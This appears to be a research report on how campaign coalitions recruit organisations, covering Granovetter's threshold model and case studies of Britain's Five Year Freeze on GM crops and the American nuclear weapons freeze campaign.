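Findings differ on how much shared beliefs matter. A meta-analysis by Holly McCammon and Van Dyke found that shared ideology was critical and sometimes sufficient on its own. But the American campaign for clean food in the late nineteenth century brought together organisations with quite different worries. The Farmers' Alliance blamed big business in the East, the Woman's Christian Temperance Union believed that impure food led people to drink, and the National Consumers' League appealed to women's duty to protect their households.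 Jeffrey Haydu, who studied the campaign, concluded that these differences helped broaden it, as one would expect if frame bridging works.

Van Dyke and Amos reconciled the findings by distinguishing loose alliances, which need little agreement, from intensive ones, whose members meet often and plan events together. The Public Welfare Foundation (2025) repeats this in its review, citing Van Dyke and Amos, so it adds no independent support. If they are right, getting a hundred organisations to sign a short demand is easier than getting ten to run a campaign together.

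Threats also bring organisations together, but most of the threats in this research were obvious to the groups concerned, such as a hostile employer, a war or the closure of an abortion clinic. Adulterated food is among the closest cases in the review to a diffuse technology risk, and even there people could point to bad food. A disputed future danger may not have the same effect.

The best-known evidence for bloc recruitment comes from the American civil rights movement. In *Political Process and the Development of Black Insurgency* (1982), the sociologist Doug McAdam argued that black churches, black colleges and southern branches of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People had grown much stronger in the decades before the mid-1950s. These institutions supplied the movement with members, leaders and ways to spread news. Churches were central to the Montgomery bus boycott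 of 1955–56, and students from black colleges led the sit-ins of 1960. In McAdam's account, congregations came to expect their members to take part in the movement, so organisers did not have to persuade churchgoers one by one.

This is good evidence that existing organisations can mobilise people on a large scale, but much weaker evidence that they will do so over a diffuse risk. The churchgoers of Montgomery suffered under segregation every day, so no one had to explain the problem to them. McAdam also thought organisations were not enough by themselves. Political conditions had to improve, and people had to come to believe protest could work.

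Paul Almeida found that union campaigns against privatisation and austerity in El Salvador and Costa Rica were more successful when the unions built broad coalitions. The coalitions may not have caused that success, since organisations may prefer to join campaigns that look likely to win. A more relevant comparison of 14 protest events, by Andrew Jones and colleagues, found that coalitions turned out more people when one organisation planned the event and the others concentrated on mobilising. Van Dyke and Amos nevertheless described research on how a coalition's form affects its success as limited. There is sound evidence that bloc recruitment can happen, but no reliable figure for how often it works.

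### Joining because others have joined

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) showed how much can depend on small differences in people's willingness to follow others. His main example was a crowd that might riot. Each person's threshold is the number or proportion of the crowd that must have joined before the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks for that person. Someone with a threshold of 0 will start alone.

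The same reasoning can apply to organisations. Suppose a campaign approaches ten of them, and each can see who has joined so far.

| Joining thresholds of the ten organisations | Number joined after each round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | all join |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 1 | only the first joins |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, with the first organisation counting as two | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 10 | all join |

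In the top row, the first organisation brings in the second, those two bring in the third, and so on. In the middle row, one organisation has a threshold of 2 instead of 1. The process stops after the first organisation joins, because none of the others will join when only one has. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6. An observer would probably conclude that the organisations in the top row were enthusiastic and those in the middle row indifferent, although nine of the ten have the same threshold in both rows.

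Granovetter expressed the process in one equation. If r(t) is the proportion that has joined by round t, and F(x) is the proportion with a threshold of x or less, then:

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

Joining stops when r no longer changes.

In the bottom row, the first organisation is so respected that the others count it as two members. The two organisations with a threshold of 2 therefore join. The rest now count the three members as four, and the process continues until all ten have joined. A national church might have this effect where a small pressure group would not.

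But the remedy is less dependable than the table suggests. It works if organisations wait for a set number of names. If they wait for a percentage, the first organisation, counted double, makes up two out of eleven, or 18 per cent, and those waiting for 20 per cent stay out. It would have to count as three to bring them in. Granovetter also simulated a crowd of 100 with the same kind of gap, where each person gave extra weight to friends, and the number joining rarely exceeded five to ten. A respected member helps most when nearly everybody respects it, and if it stays out, its absence may count double too.

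Chance also affects how many organisations join. Suppose each of ten organisations is equally likely to have any threshold from 0 to 9. The probability that none has a threshold of 0, so that nobody joins, is 0.9 to the power of 10, or 35 per cent. In a further 13 per cent of cases, exactly one has a threshold of 0 and none has a threshold of 1, so only one joins. The same campaign could therefore fail in one country and recruit every organisation in another, even if the organisations in both were equally willing to join.

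The model leaves out much that matters to organisations. For example, it assumes that they react only to those that have already joined, but organisations can also coordinate beforehand. In the middle row, the two organisations with a threshold of 2 could agree to join at the same time. Each would then have two companions, the other and the first member, and the remaining seven would follow. Campaigns therefore have good reason to recruit several organisations privately and announce them on the same day.

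Granovetter's basic model also leaves out Olson's problem, that an organisation may decide a campaign with fifty members can manage without it. The model assumes that once enough others have joined, an organisation will want to stay in however many more follow. Thresholds can change too, for instance when a trigger event makes the risk seem more serious or a company threatens to sue.

Evidence for the threshold model is hard to obtain, because nobody can observe an organisation's threshold before it acts. UNISON backed electoral reform after four other Labour-affiliated unions had, but that does not mean it was waiting for four. If thresholds are inferred from the order of joining, the model fits any sequence. Several organisations might also join in quick succession because they are all responding to the same news, as in Max Weber's example of people putting up umbrellas when it starts to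 rain.

Granovetter described one real test, in which David Dozier in 1977 used data on when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier estimated thresholds from 18 villages and used them to predict the outcome in the other five. His predictions were worse than those of ordinary methods when the women's characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, and far better when they explained more than half. Granovetter urged caution because some of those characteristics could not have been measured before the women made their decisions.

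That test concerned individuals, whereas an organisation's threshold may depend on a vote, a new general secretary or the date of the next conference. The Win Without War study shows that relationships between organisations help to explain who joins, but not that any organisation waited for a particular number of others to join first. For organisations, the model is best used to explain why a campaign can stall despite widespread sympathy.

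### How much a member gives

The model treats an organisation as either in or out, but members of the same coalition can have very different levels of commitment. At the lowest level, an organisation lets the campaign use its name. At the next, it provides staff to attend meetings, write briefings or lobby officials. At the third, it gives money through a fee, a donation or a share of the campaign's costs. The highest level is mobilisation, where it asks its own members to write letters, attend meetings, march or vote. The order is approximate, since a wealthy charity may find it easier to give money than to spare a policy officer.

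An organisation can get involved in a campaign at several levels at once. Warwick UNISON's branch motion *Demilitarisation of Warwick University partnerships for ethical investment* proposed affiliating to the Palestine Solidarity Campaign, setting up a working group and encouraging members to attend protests. Staff can also do substantial work on an issue without any outside campaign. The TUC's *General Council Report 2026* describes work on AI with hundreds of union representatives, officers and leaders, a forum on collective bargaining, and a pilot project with nine education unions.

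A signature is weak evidence of any of this, because an executive can often give it without consulting the members, who may never hear about it. A resolution that members have voted on is better evidence. The 91,998 selections in the 2025–26 WI process correspond to about half the membership, so many women had at least looked at the shortlist. But choosing a favourite from it takes much less effort than campaigning, and members are free to ignore a resolution after it passes. Essex WI announced one successful resolution as the basis of a campaign that "all members are invited to work on".

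The deeper levels seem to affect whether a coalition lasts. Brian Obach, whose research Van Dyke and Amos review, studied a network of unions and environmental groups in Wisconsin that collapsed after ten years. Unions had supplied support staff and means of communication, and losing these was an important reason for the collapse, along with ideological differences and poor communication.

Signatures can help a campaign grow because other organisations count them when deciding whether to join. An organisation may need to see fewer others involved before it signs than before it commits staff, so signatures can build up much faster than practical help. For example, if ten unions with 200,000 members each sign a demand, the campaign can claim to represent two million people, though this counts some people twice. But if only one of those unions asks its members to write to their MPs, and 1 per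 cent do, the campaign gets 2,000 letters.

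## How a British campaign for a freeze on GM crops grew from 29 groups to 120

In February 1999 a group of British organisations calling itself the Genetic Engineering Alliance launched the Five Year Freeze, a campaign for a moratorium on GM crops and food. Members of this umbrella campaign kept their own identities and agreed only on a short common demand. Times Higher Education named 29 members that week, when supporters took to the streets of Westminster. By November 2001 the campaign claimed 120 national organisations with over 4 million members, in its *Govt's record on GM fails to protect the environment and consumer choice* (2001).

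The coalition wanted to halt three things for at least five years: growing GM plants or producing GM farm animals commercially; importing GM food, crops and animals; and patenting genetic resources for food and farming. None of these halts would have stopped scientific research. Norman Baker, a Liberal Democrat MP, sponsored a House of Commons motion, *Five-Year Freeze on Genetically-Modified Crops* (UK Parliament, 1999), with almost the same demands.

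### A demand that did not call GM food harmful

The campaign also named six matters for the government to settle while the moratorium lasted. It repeated them to the prime minister, Tony Blair, five years later, in a letter that a website opposed to GM crops republished as GMWatch's *A letter to Tony Blair from 120 UK NGOs* (2004):

- a system that lets people choose products free of genetic engineering
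- public involvement in deciding whether genetic engineering is needed and how to regulate it
- prevention of "genetic pollution", the spread of modified genes into the environment
- strict legal liability for harm to people or the environment, so that whoever released the organism would pay even without having been careless
- an independent assessment of patents on genetic resources
- an independent assessment of the social and economic effects on farmers

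Someone who thought GM soya was safe to eat could agree with all six. Human health comes up only under liability, as one kind of harm that somebody might have to pay for. The campaign told Blair that its members all believed it was "premature" to commercialise GM crops while so little was known about their possible effects on health, the environment and society. An organisation with no scientists on its staff can defend that claim about the state of knowledge more easily than a claim that GM food makes people ill.

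The six also gave very different organisations a reason to join. A development charity could focus on patents and farmers, and a council on choice for the people it fed. Representing school cooks and other council workers may have influenced UNISON's decision, but the campaign's papers do not record its reasons.

Signing also committed each member to less than the full list of demands suggests. *Feeding or Fooling the World* (2002), the Five Year Freeze's briefing on world hunger, explained that each organisation gave formal support in the areas where it had "specific competence", acknowledged the other members' expertise in their own fields, and supported the overall call for a freeze. UNISON therefore didn't need a position on how far pollen travels, and could refer a journalist who asked about it to GeneWatch.

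This flexibility created a problem later, because the campaign had not said how to judge when the six matters were settled. Its 2001 audit set the government dozens of targets across nine policy areas, such as suspending its field trials and requiring farmers to get the consent of neighbours and beekeepers within six kilometres before planting a GM crop. When the five years ran out in February 2004, the campaign decided that the government had not dealt with most of its original concerns and called for the moratorium to continue. Organisations that had signed up for a pause of at least five years were now supporting one with no end date. The campaign later renamed itself GM Freeze.

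Members also disagreed about what should follow a moratorium, though they could still support one. When councils took up the idea of a five-year ban, Doug Parr of Greenpeace called it the first step to a ban on GM food and crops. Barbara Gill, who chaired the NFWI, wrote in 2003 that her organisation had never been opposed to GM crops in themselves.

The same difference came up over contamination, meaning the accidental presence of GM material in other crops. In its 2001 audit the campaign asked for a labelling threshold of 0.1 per cent, the lowest level that tests could detect. In the next target, it asked the government to support European rules that allowed no contamination. In its 2004 letter to Blair, it settled on a maximum of 0.1 per cent and added in brackets that some members would call for zero, which let it publish a figure without making its members choose. A zero limit comes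 close to a permanent ban because no farmer could guarantee it, whereas a farmer growing GM maize a long way from other maize might be able to meet a limit of 0.1 per cent.

### Who joined early, late or never

The campaign published full lists of its supporters in 2001, 2002 and 2004. These lists and press reports from 1999 show roughly the order in which groups joined.

| Date | Members claimed | Some of those who had joined by then |
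|---|---|---|
| Launch, February 1999 | 29 | Friends of the Earth, Greenpeace, Christian Aid, ActionAid, Soil Association, Townswomen's Guilds, Iceland Foods |
| About a week later | 36 | Compassion in World Farming, Council for the Protection of Rural England, Pesticides Trust |
| May 1999 | over 50 | |
| November 2001 | 120 | NFWI, UNISON, Transport and General Workers' Union, Local Government Association, Oxfam |
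| March 2004 | 125 | Scottish and Welsh beekeepers' associations, Campaign for the Protection of Rural Wales |

The figure of 36 comes from The Irish Times' *Opponents of GM food welcome call for 5-year ban*. The May figure comes from *Five Year Freeze Campaign* (1999), a Nottingham Friends of the Earth web page that also offered postcards to send to MPs.

Most of the founders already worked on food, farming, the environment or poverty abroad, and at least four, including GeneWatch and the Genetics Forum, worked specifically on genetics. Under a strict definition of a mainstream group, the most striking founding member was the Townswomen's Guilds, a national women's organisation with no special interest in biotechnology. The founders did not include any trade unions.

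By November 2001 the campaign's members included three unions: UNISON, the Transport and General Workers' Union and the much smaller Bakers, Food and Allied Workers Union. The NFWI, Oxfam, the Muslim Council of Great Britain and the Chartered Institute of Environmental Health were also members. All of these organisations joined in the 33 months after the launch, but the lists do not show whether UNISON joined before or after the NFWI. The lists therefore cannot be used to determine whether large organisations were waiting for one another, as a threshold model would predict.

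The coalition gained at least seven members a month in its first three months, a little over two a month for the next two and a half years, and five in total between November 2001 and March 2004. The fastest growth came when GM food was in the news nearly every day. By 2001 the campaign may also have run out of large organisations willing to join. Most of the ten new names in *Five Year Freeze renews its commitment to a moratorium on GM*, a release gmfreeman posted in 2004, are small or specialised groups.

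Few members left. Of the 29 founders, 28 were still on the list in November 2001, allowing for small differences in spelling. Genetix Snowball, an activist group, was off the list by October 2002, and the Muslim Council by March 2004. The campaign did not explain either departure in its releases.

Some organisations wanted much the same thing but never joined. In May 1999 the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' professional body and union, called for a moratorium on commercial planting until scientists agreed about the long-term environmental effects, as Beecham reported in *BMA calls for halt on GM crops*. It accepted that GM food might bring lower prices and better nutrition. The BMA is on none of the lists. The National Trust, the Consumers' Association and the National Consumer Council are not on them either, but all three wrote to Blair in March 2004, alongside the NFWI and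 UNISON, to demand that he postpone GM crops. An organisation that issues its own statement controls the wording, which is particularly important for a body that promotes itself as a source of impartial advice. No Christian denomination joined, though Christian Aid and several smaller Christian groups did.

The National Farmers' Union opposed a moratorium, arguing that existing rules would keep unsafe crops off the market, according to Farmers Weekly's *NFU rejects moratorium on GM food* (1999). Experts were also divided. In the same month as the BMA's statement, a Nuffield Council on Bioethics working party concluded in *Genetically modified crops* that there was too little evidence of actual or potential harm to justify a moratorium on research, field trials or limited release.

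### Counting 4 million members

The November 2001 list has 121 entries, but the Genetics Forum appears twice, once under its own name and once as "Splice (Genetics Forum)". Counting it once gives 120. About a quarter are companies or magazines, such as Pret A Manger, the Body Shop and *Resurgence*, which have customers or readers but no members in the ordinary sense. Two are political parties. Most of the entries are accurately described as "national organisations", but the number of mainstream civil society groups was well below 120.

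The campaign did not explain how it calculated the figure of 4 million. If it added up the memberships of its member organisations, it counted people twice if they belonged to two of them, such as UNISON and the Wildlife Trusts. If each person belonged to an average of 1.25 member organisations, for instance, 4 million memberships would mean 3.2 million people. The total probably does not include the residents of councils in the Local Government Association, because it would then be far larger than 4 million.

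A few very big organisations account for most of any such membership total. *The Guardian* put the combined membership of the nine bodies that wrote to Blair in March 2004 at 8 million, twice what the whole coalition had claimed. The nine included the National Trust, which did not belong to the coalition. A campaign that wants a large headcount therefore gains more from recruiting one such body than from recruiting fifty small ones.

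### How two large members made up their minds

The NFWI's decision is the best documented. In 1999 its annual meeting adopted a resolution from Ickenham Village Afternoon WI in Middlesex that called on ministers to halt commercial cultivation and imports of GM food for at least five years (NFWI, 2025). Gill later described the vote as overwhelming.

WI members had been passing similar resolutions for decades. In 1969 they asked the government to ban cyclamates, a group of artificial sweeteners, until scientists had tested their long-term effects more thoroughly. In 1987 they opposed the irradiation of food until there was a reliable way to detect it and more was known about its effects. In 1990 they asked for a ban on bovine somatotropin, a hormone that makes cows give more milk, and in 1992 they asked for a delay to European rules on patenting life forms until the public had debated them.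 A moratorium on GM food was therefore a familiar kind of request about a new product to WI members in 1999, and campaigners did not have to teach them to think that way.

They may not have approached her at all. If resolutions already took about a year to reach the annual meeting, the women of Ickenham proposed theirs in 1998, before the Freeze had launched. Its five-year figure is so close to the coalition's that someone who helped draft it had probably heard the idea from campaigners, but the resolution still had to get through the organisation's own selection process. The resolution also left out patents. The 1992 resolution partly filled that gap, and the "specific competence" rule covered the rest.

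The Local Government Association, which represented about 450 councils in England and Wales, also acted after its members did. Because its members are elected authorities, it counts as civil society only in a loose sense. In December 1998 West Sussex banned GM food from school meals, which Riley believed was the first such ban (*Council bans GM food from school meals*, 1998). A month later the Food Commission, a campaign group for healthier food, found that 21 of the 33 London councils it surveyed had official policies against GM food (*More schools reject GM food*, Farmers Weekly, 1999).

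The association's public protection committee took up the question on 24 February 1999, days after the Freeze's launch, and recommended that councils keep GM food out of schools and care homes for five years. The Independent reported its reasons in *Councils ban GM food in schools*. The association argued that councils should be cautious because they buy food for young children and elderly people, who cannot easily refuse what they are given. It called on the government to apply the precautionary principle. It also argued that public confidence in GM food was so low that councils should stop using it until scientists had investigated properly. This last argument holds even if the public was mistaken. Councils already had experience of withdrawing a food, having taken beef off school menus during the BSE scare.

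The Freeze congratulated the association, which later became a member. The association's action was probably the most useful thing any member did, because councils could act without waiting for the government. The Independent reported later in 1999 that more than 250 councils had banned GM ingredients from school meals. Most members had no comparable power, and some may have given little beyond their names.

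Scientists for Global Responsibility, a much smaller member, reached the same position by debating genetic engineering at its conference in November 1998 and then online. Its committee's statement (Scientists for Global Responsibility, 1999) acknowledges that some GM crops might reduce pesticide use, but most members thought that nobody had investigated the consequences sufficiently.

The wording was less successful abroad. In June 2001 British groups proposed a five-year moratorium to the Associated Country Women of the World, an international federation of rural women's organisations. *World delegates split over GM* (The Western Producer, 2001) reported that the groups withdrew the proposal after American delegates resisted. The meeting instead passed softer resolutions asking for more study.

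### "GM Nation?" and the charge of packed meetings

In the summer of 2003 the government sponsored a national debate called "GM Nation?", which held public meetings around the country and invited people to send in their views. Both sides prepared for it. *'Independent' groups share pro-GM common ground* (Rowell, 2003) described large environmental groups, backed by the Freeze's members, opposing the biotechnology industry, which had the support of most scientific bodies and the American government. The industry's lobby group had a £250,000 public relations campaign aimed at regulators, legislators, retailers and consumer groups. Rowell was publishing a critical book on GM food, so his account of the industry's allies is not neutral.

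The results, published in September, showed strong hostility to GM crops. Andy Coghlan of *New Scientist* then reported evidence that opponents had "hijacked" the meetings. Observers had counted five opponents for every person who was neutral or in favour. Coghlan wrote that groups such as the NFWI had used their websites to urge members to attend in force.

Gill's reply is in GMWatch's *WI response to claims they fixed the public debate* (2003). The debate opened on 3 June and closed to submissions on 18 July, which she thought was far too little time for her members to find out about the meetings, let alone organise their own. The NFWI had encouraged them to take part whatever they thought of GM crops. She asked why anyone should accuse a membership organisation of hijacking a public debate by telling its members about it, and suggested that the five-to-one ratio might simply reflect public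 opinion. GMWatch added that the debate's steering board had found no evidence of hijacking.

Gill's answer to the accusation of organised packing is convincing, but her explanation of the ratio is not. People who are angry about a subject are much more likely to attend a public meeting on it than people who have no strong opinion. The meetings could therefore have drawn five opponents for every other person even if the public was only mildly doubtful and nobody had organised anything. Attendance was a poor measure of how many people felt strongly, though it was good evidence that many did.

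The row also exposed a weakness of recruiting mainstream groups to a campaign. The NFWI was valuable to the coalition because nobody thought of it as an anti-GM organisation, but once it encouraged its members to turn up, a critic could describe it as one. Gill relied on the moratorium's careful wording to resist this, insisting that her members wanted proper systems and a choice and were not asking for 100 per cent certainty. That defence was out of date less than a year later, when the NFWI's members passed a resolution in 2004 from Belmont and District WI in Herefordshire. The resolution "strongly opposes the growing of GM crops in the UK" and calls on the government to prohibit them.

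### What kept GM crops out of British shops and fields

British shops got rid of most GM ingredients without any law requiring it. The frozen-food chain Iceland announced in March 1998 that it would remove them from its own-brand products. Edge (2006), in *Challenges and Opportunities for Global Civil Society*, dates this announcement to 18 March 1999, which appears to be a year too late. Marks & Spencer removed GM products from its shelves in the week of 19 March 1999, and *Beef still banned by many councils* (Tes, 1999) described it as the first major high-street store to do so. Edge records that Unilever UK, Nestlé and Cadbury Schweppes soon promised to remove GM ingredients from some or all of their products in response to consumers' concerns.

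The coalition cannot take much credit for this. Iceland had changed its products before the Freeze existed, then joined as a founder. It had a commercial interest in a campaign that supported shoppers' wariness. Marks & Spencer acted about a month after the launch, when the same headlines were attracting new members to the coalition. Edge argues that activists changed the companies' minds by targeting them directly, but she is writing about the whole movement. Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace were already campaigning on GM food and would have continued without the coalition.

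The European Union's halt to approvals has a similar problem of timing, and accounts differ on when it began. Edge dates it to 1998, the year the EU approved its last GM products before the halt, in October. A World Trade Organization panel, ruling in 2006 on a complaint by the United States, Canada and Argentina, found that it had lasted from June 1999 to August 2003. In June 1999 five governments, led by France, declared that they would block new approvals until there were stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM products. The panel's end date is the day it was appointed, but approvals did not resume until May 2004.

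A British coalition can hardly have caused the halt, whether it began in October 1998 or June 1999. The first date is before the Freeze was launched. The second is four months after the launch, but the British government opposed the halt, a position summed up by the headline of Castle and Brown's report (1999), *UK rejects total ban on GM crops*.

The main obstacle in British fields was a set of farm-scale trials, which ministers announced in October 1998. Scientists would compare the wildlife in fields of GM and ordinary crops while the first plantings remained limited (edie, *Government announces fuller evaluations of growing genetically modified crops*). In March 1999 ministers rejected a full moratorium (Hansard, *HC Deb 11 March 1999 vol 327 c337W*, 1999), although English Nature, their adviser on wildlife, had recommended one for some crops. That November they renewed an agreement with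 the industry, and Lord Whitty told the House of Lords that there would be "no general unrestricted cultivation" of GM crops during three years of trials (Hansard, *HL Deb 11 November 1999 vol 606 c234WA*, 1999).

This gave the coalition much of its first demand, but in a way it disliked. It wanted the trials suspended because they released GM crops into the countryside before scientists had done the basic research. The trials found that GM beet and oilseed rape were worse for wildlife than the ordinary crops, and the campaign cited this when it called for a ban on both. GM maize did better, but the campaign rejected that result because farmers had sprayed the ordinary maize with atrazine, a weedkiller that was about to become illegal. Accepting only some of the findings was convenient for the campaign, but its objection to the maize result was sound. A cross-party committee of MPs called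 the maize comparison invalid for the same reason in March 2004, according to GMWatch's *Perry's work not "credible science" say MPs* (2004), which reprints a report from *The Guardian*.

On 9 March 2004, a month after the coalition's letter to Blair and four days after the nine organisations' letter, the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, approved the commercial growing of GM maize in principle but rejected GM beet and oilseed rape as grown in the trials. The approval carried conditions, and the industry, not the taxpayer, would have to fund any compensation for farmers whose crops were contaminated. Three weeks later Bayer, which owned the maize, abandoned it, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. British farmers planted no commercial GM crops that year.

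The European halt would not have prevented that planting, because this maize had won European approval in 1998, before the halt began. The trials had delayed planting until 2004. Bayer then had to find buyers in a country where shops and food companies had promised to avoid GM ingredients. In July 2003 the Liberal Democrats had already welcomed reports that a Downing Street study found no economic case for growing GM crops (*Lack of economic demand makes GM crops unviable in UK*, 2003).

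If the coalition influenced the 2004 decision, it most likely did so through the condition about compensation. Strict liability had been one of the coalition's six matters since 1999, and ministers had little to gain from telling the Women's Institutes, the largest public service union and the local councils that taxpayers would pay for contaminated crops. But the government's own advisory commission on biotechnology had recently reported on the same problem, and Beckett might have imposed the condition even without the Freeze.

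## How the American nuclear freeze campaign gained broad support and lost its unity

In December 1979, the American defence researcher Randall Forsberg spoke to a gathering of peace groups whose main demand was that the United States stop making and deploying nuclear weapons. She suggested that they ask the Soviet Union to stop as well. The historian Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, quotes her as telling them that "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you".

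Earlier that year Forsberg had wanted to pair the freeze with an end to military intervention abroad, but she dropped the second aim before the speech. In April 1980 her institute and three peace groups published the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". It proposed that the two superpowers agree to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry them. The Call became the founding document of the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign.

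### Why so many organisations could support it

Others had already proposed a freeze, including President Lyndon Johnson in the 1960s and Senator Mark Hatfield in 1979, according to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, had called for a unilateral freeze, which a trade unionist who feared Soviet missiles would have struggled to support. Mobilization for Survival, the coalition that Forsberg addressed, had proposed a three-year moratorium on both nuclear weapons and nuclear power, which would have been hard for a trade unionist who worked in a power station to support.

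Forsberg's version avoided both problems. Campaigners could argue that a mutual halt would preserve the balance between the two countries and leave the United States no weaker. This mattered to American unions, most of which had supported a strong defence throughout the Cold War. It also let churches support the freeze without adopting pacifism.

The demand for a bilateral freeze had a weakness, because American voters could put pressure on only one of the two governments. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), which is sceptical of disarmament campaigns, argues that they are much more likely to affect democracies than dictatorships. The Call could not change that, but under its terms the United States would stop only if the Soviet Union agreed to do the same.

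The demand was also short enough to put to a town meeting. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) contrasts the demand's clarity with the complexity of most arms negotiations. In *How to Save the World*, the sociologist David Meyer observes that movements build around demands that fit on a placard, and that each kind of organisation then works in its usual way. Clergy wrote sermons and pastoral letters about nuclear weapons, and teachers designed courses. A nurses' association could talk about burns and radiation without taking a position on the number of warheads per missile, much as UNISON could later support the GM freeze without expert knowledge of pollen.

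But the demand for a freeze depended on the technical claim that the American and Soviet arsenals were roughly equal. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* disputed this at the time, arguing that the Soviet Union was ahead in strategic weapons and would be unlikely to trade away that advantage. Few school administrators could have judged who was right, so they had to rely on bodies such as the Union of Concerned Scientists, which backed the freeze.

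The organisers also took care to look respectable. They turned down offers of office space from East Coast peace groups and set up their headquarters in St Louis, in the Midwest. Their first national coordinator, Randy Kehler, had gone to prison for refusing to cooperate with the draft during the Vietnam War, but Wittner describes him as clean-cut and keen to keep the campaign in the mainstream.

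### From town meetings to Congress

Forsberg and a fellow activist, George Sommaripa, planned to win over peace groups, then major interest groups, then the wider public before taking the issue into elections. Kehler and other local supporters moved sooner, collecting over 12,000 signatures by November 1980 to put the freeze on the ballot in western Massachusetts. It won in 59 of 62 towns, including 30 of the 33 that Reagan carried in the presidential election on the same day.

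| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | Local ballots in western Massachusetts | Passed in 59 of 62 towns |
| March 1982 | Vermont town meetings | 159 of 180 in favour |
| 12 June 1982 | Demonstration in New York | Nearly a million people |
| September and November 1982 | Referendums in ten states | Passed in nine |
| 3 May 1983 | Catholic bishops' letter on war and peace | Adopted by 238 votes to 9 |
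| 4 May 1983 | Freeze resolution in the House of Representatives | Passed by 278 votes to 149 |
| October 1983 | Freeze resolution in the Senate | Defeated |

Nine of the ten state referendums took place in November 1982; Wisconsin had voted in September. The ten state votes, together with ballots in Washington, D.C., and 37 cities and counties, covered about a third of the American electorate. By November 1983, more than 370 city councils and one or both houses of 23 state legislatures had also endorsed the freeze.

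Wittner counts hundreds of national organisations among the supporters, many of which had never taken a position on defence before. They included the American Nurses Association, the Young Women's Christian Association, the National Education Association, 25 national unions and eventually the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. All the major religious bodies except the fundamentalist denominations expressed support. By the strict test of a mainstream group, the freeze campaign recruited far more successfully than the British GM campaign, which no Christian denomination joined.

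Like the British Medical Association on GM crops, the Catholic bishops supported the substance of the campaign's demand but kept control of the wording. Their letter recommended immediate, bilateral and verifiable agreements to halt the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons, which was nearly the same as Forsberg's demand. The drafting committee had weakened "halt" to "curb" in the third draft, but the bishops restored "halt" before the final vote. They explained in a footnote that they had chosen their own language because they did not want to be identified with any one political initiative.

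The campaign's most active supporters worked in its local chapters. Kleidman (1994), in *Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations*, estimated that there were 1,800 chapters with between 45,000 and 72,000 volunteers. The campaign's petitions had more than 2.3 million signatures, or only two or three active volunteers for every hundred signatures. At its peak, the national office had 25 paid staff and a budget of $1.3 million a year, and state and local groups employed the equivalent of another 55 people.

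Most of this growth came a year or more after the Call was published, so the wording alone cannot explain it. President Reagan took office in January 1981, began a large military build-up and appointed officials who talked openly of fighting and winning a nuclear war. In August he announced that the United States would produce neutron bombs, and more than two dozen organisations, including religious denominations, signed a protest letter. The following April, people in 650 communities took part in Ground Zero Week, a week of talks and vigils about the effects of nuclear war. Its organiser, Roger Molander, had worked for the National Security Council under three presidents.

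Meyer argues that nuclear weapons usually become a public issue when experts disagree and those losing the argument inside government appeal to the public. Molander's career fits that account. The Call gave newly frightened organisations a demand they could adopt at once, but much of their fear came from Reagan's policies.

### Disagreements about what the freeze was for

Supporters agreed on halting the arms race but not on why it existed or what should follow a halt. The sociologist Robert Benford studied these arguments among disarmament groups in Austin, Texas, in his 1993 paper *Frame Disputes within the Nuclear Disarmament Movement*. He used "frame dispute" to mean a disagreement within a movement about how to interpret or present the problem, and he distinguished disputes over the cause, the remedy, and how to make the message appeal to people. He called the last kind frame resonance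 disputes.

The textbook chapter *The Role of Ideas* recounts that some groups in Austin wanted to campaign against underlying causes such as the power of the weapons industry, while others preferred to focus on the policies and politicians driving the arms race. These aims lead to different decisions about what to do next, even if the groups can collect signatures for the same petition. A group that blames the weapons industry has little reason to stop campaigning when Congress passes a resolution, whereas one that blames the president may put its effort into the next election.

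Disputes about presentation could also determine who joined. The organisers of the New York demonstration chose the theme "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs", which gave unions and anti-poverty groups their own reason to march. In California, campaigners drafted a referendum that likewise asked the government to move money from nuclear weapons to human needs, but they removed that clause after polls showed that the measure would lose. The shorter version passed with only about 52 per cent of the vote.

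The clause might not have sunk the referendum, since the poll was taken before the campaign and opinion could have changed. But with a margin of about two points, losing even a small group of fiscal conservatives could have been enough. A demonstration needs several hundred thousand committed people, while a referendum needs half the voters, including many who would never march. Linking the freeze to human needs could therefore help in New York and hurt in California. But without that link, groups that had joined to get money for schools or housing were now working for a measure that offered them none.

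The national campaign could not settle such arguments for its local chapters. Kleidman found that the national office guided the chapters but did not direct them. Their independence helped the campaign grow quickly in very different places, but it also left nobody with the authority to tell them what the freeze meant.

### Competition between allied groups

Even groups that agreed about policy often competed for the same members, donors and publicity, and a donor had no reason to fund two groups that seemed identical. Will Hathaway and David Meyer examined this problem among peace lobbyists in Washington in *Competition and Cooperation in Movement Coalitions* (1993). They argued that allied groups try to appear united to Congress while emphasising their differences to their own supporters.

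Meyer reports that peace groups find this tension easier to manage while a movement is growing and tend to differentiate themselves when money is short. Suppose five groups share a pool of 100,000 donors. If the pool doubles, all five can grow even while they cooperate on one petition. If it then falls by half, each group can keep its income only by taking donors from the others, so it has a stronger incentive to advertise its own brand of peace work.

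Campaign groups can reduce conflict by dividing the work. During the campaign against nuclear testing in the late 1950s, the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) concentrated on lobbying and public education, while the smaller Committee for Nonviolent Action sailed ships into the Pacific testing area. Neither group could easily have done the other's job, so they had less reason to compete.

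Existing peace organisations created a separate body to run the freeze campaign, partly because they were poorly equipped to absorb a rush of new volunteers. The new body then attracted foundations and large donors of its own, which made it a potential rival to the groups that had founded it. *Professionals, Homemakers, and Moral Witnesses* (2025), a study of the movement's funding, adds that foundation money has typically arrived late. A campaign can therefore be hiring staff just as public interest begins to fade.

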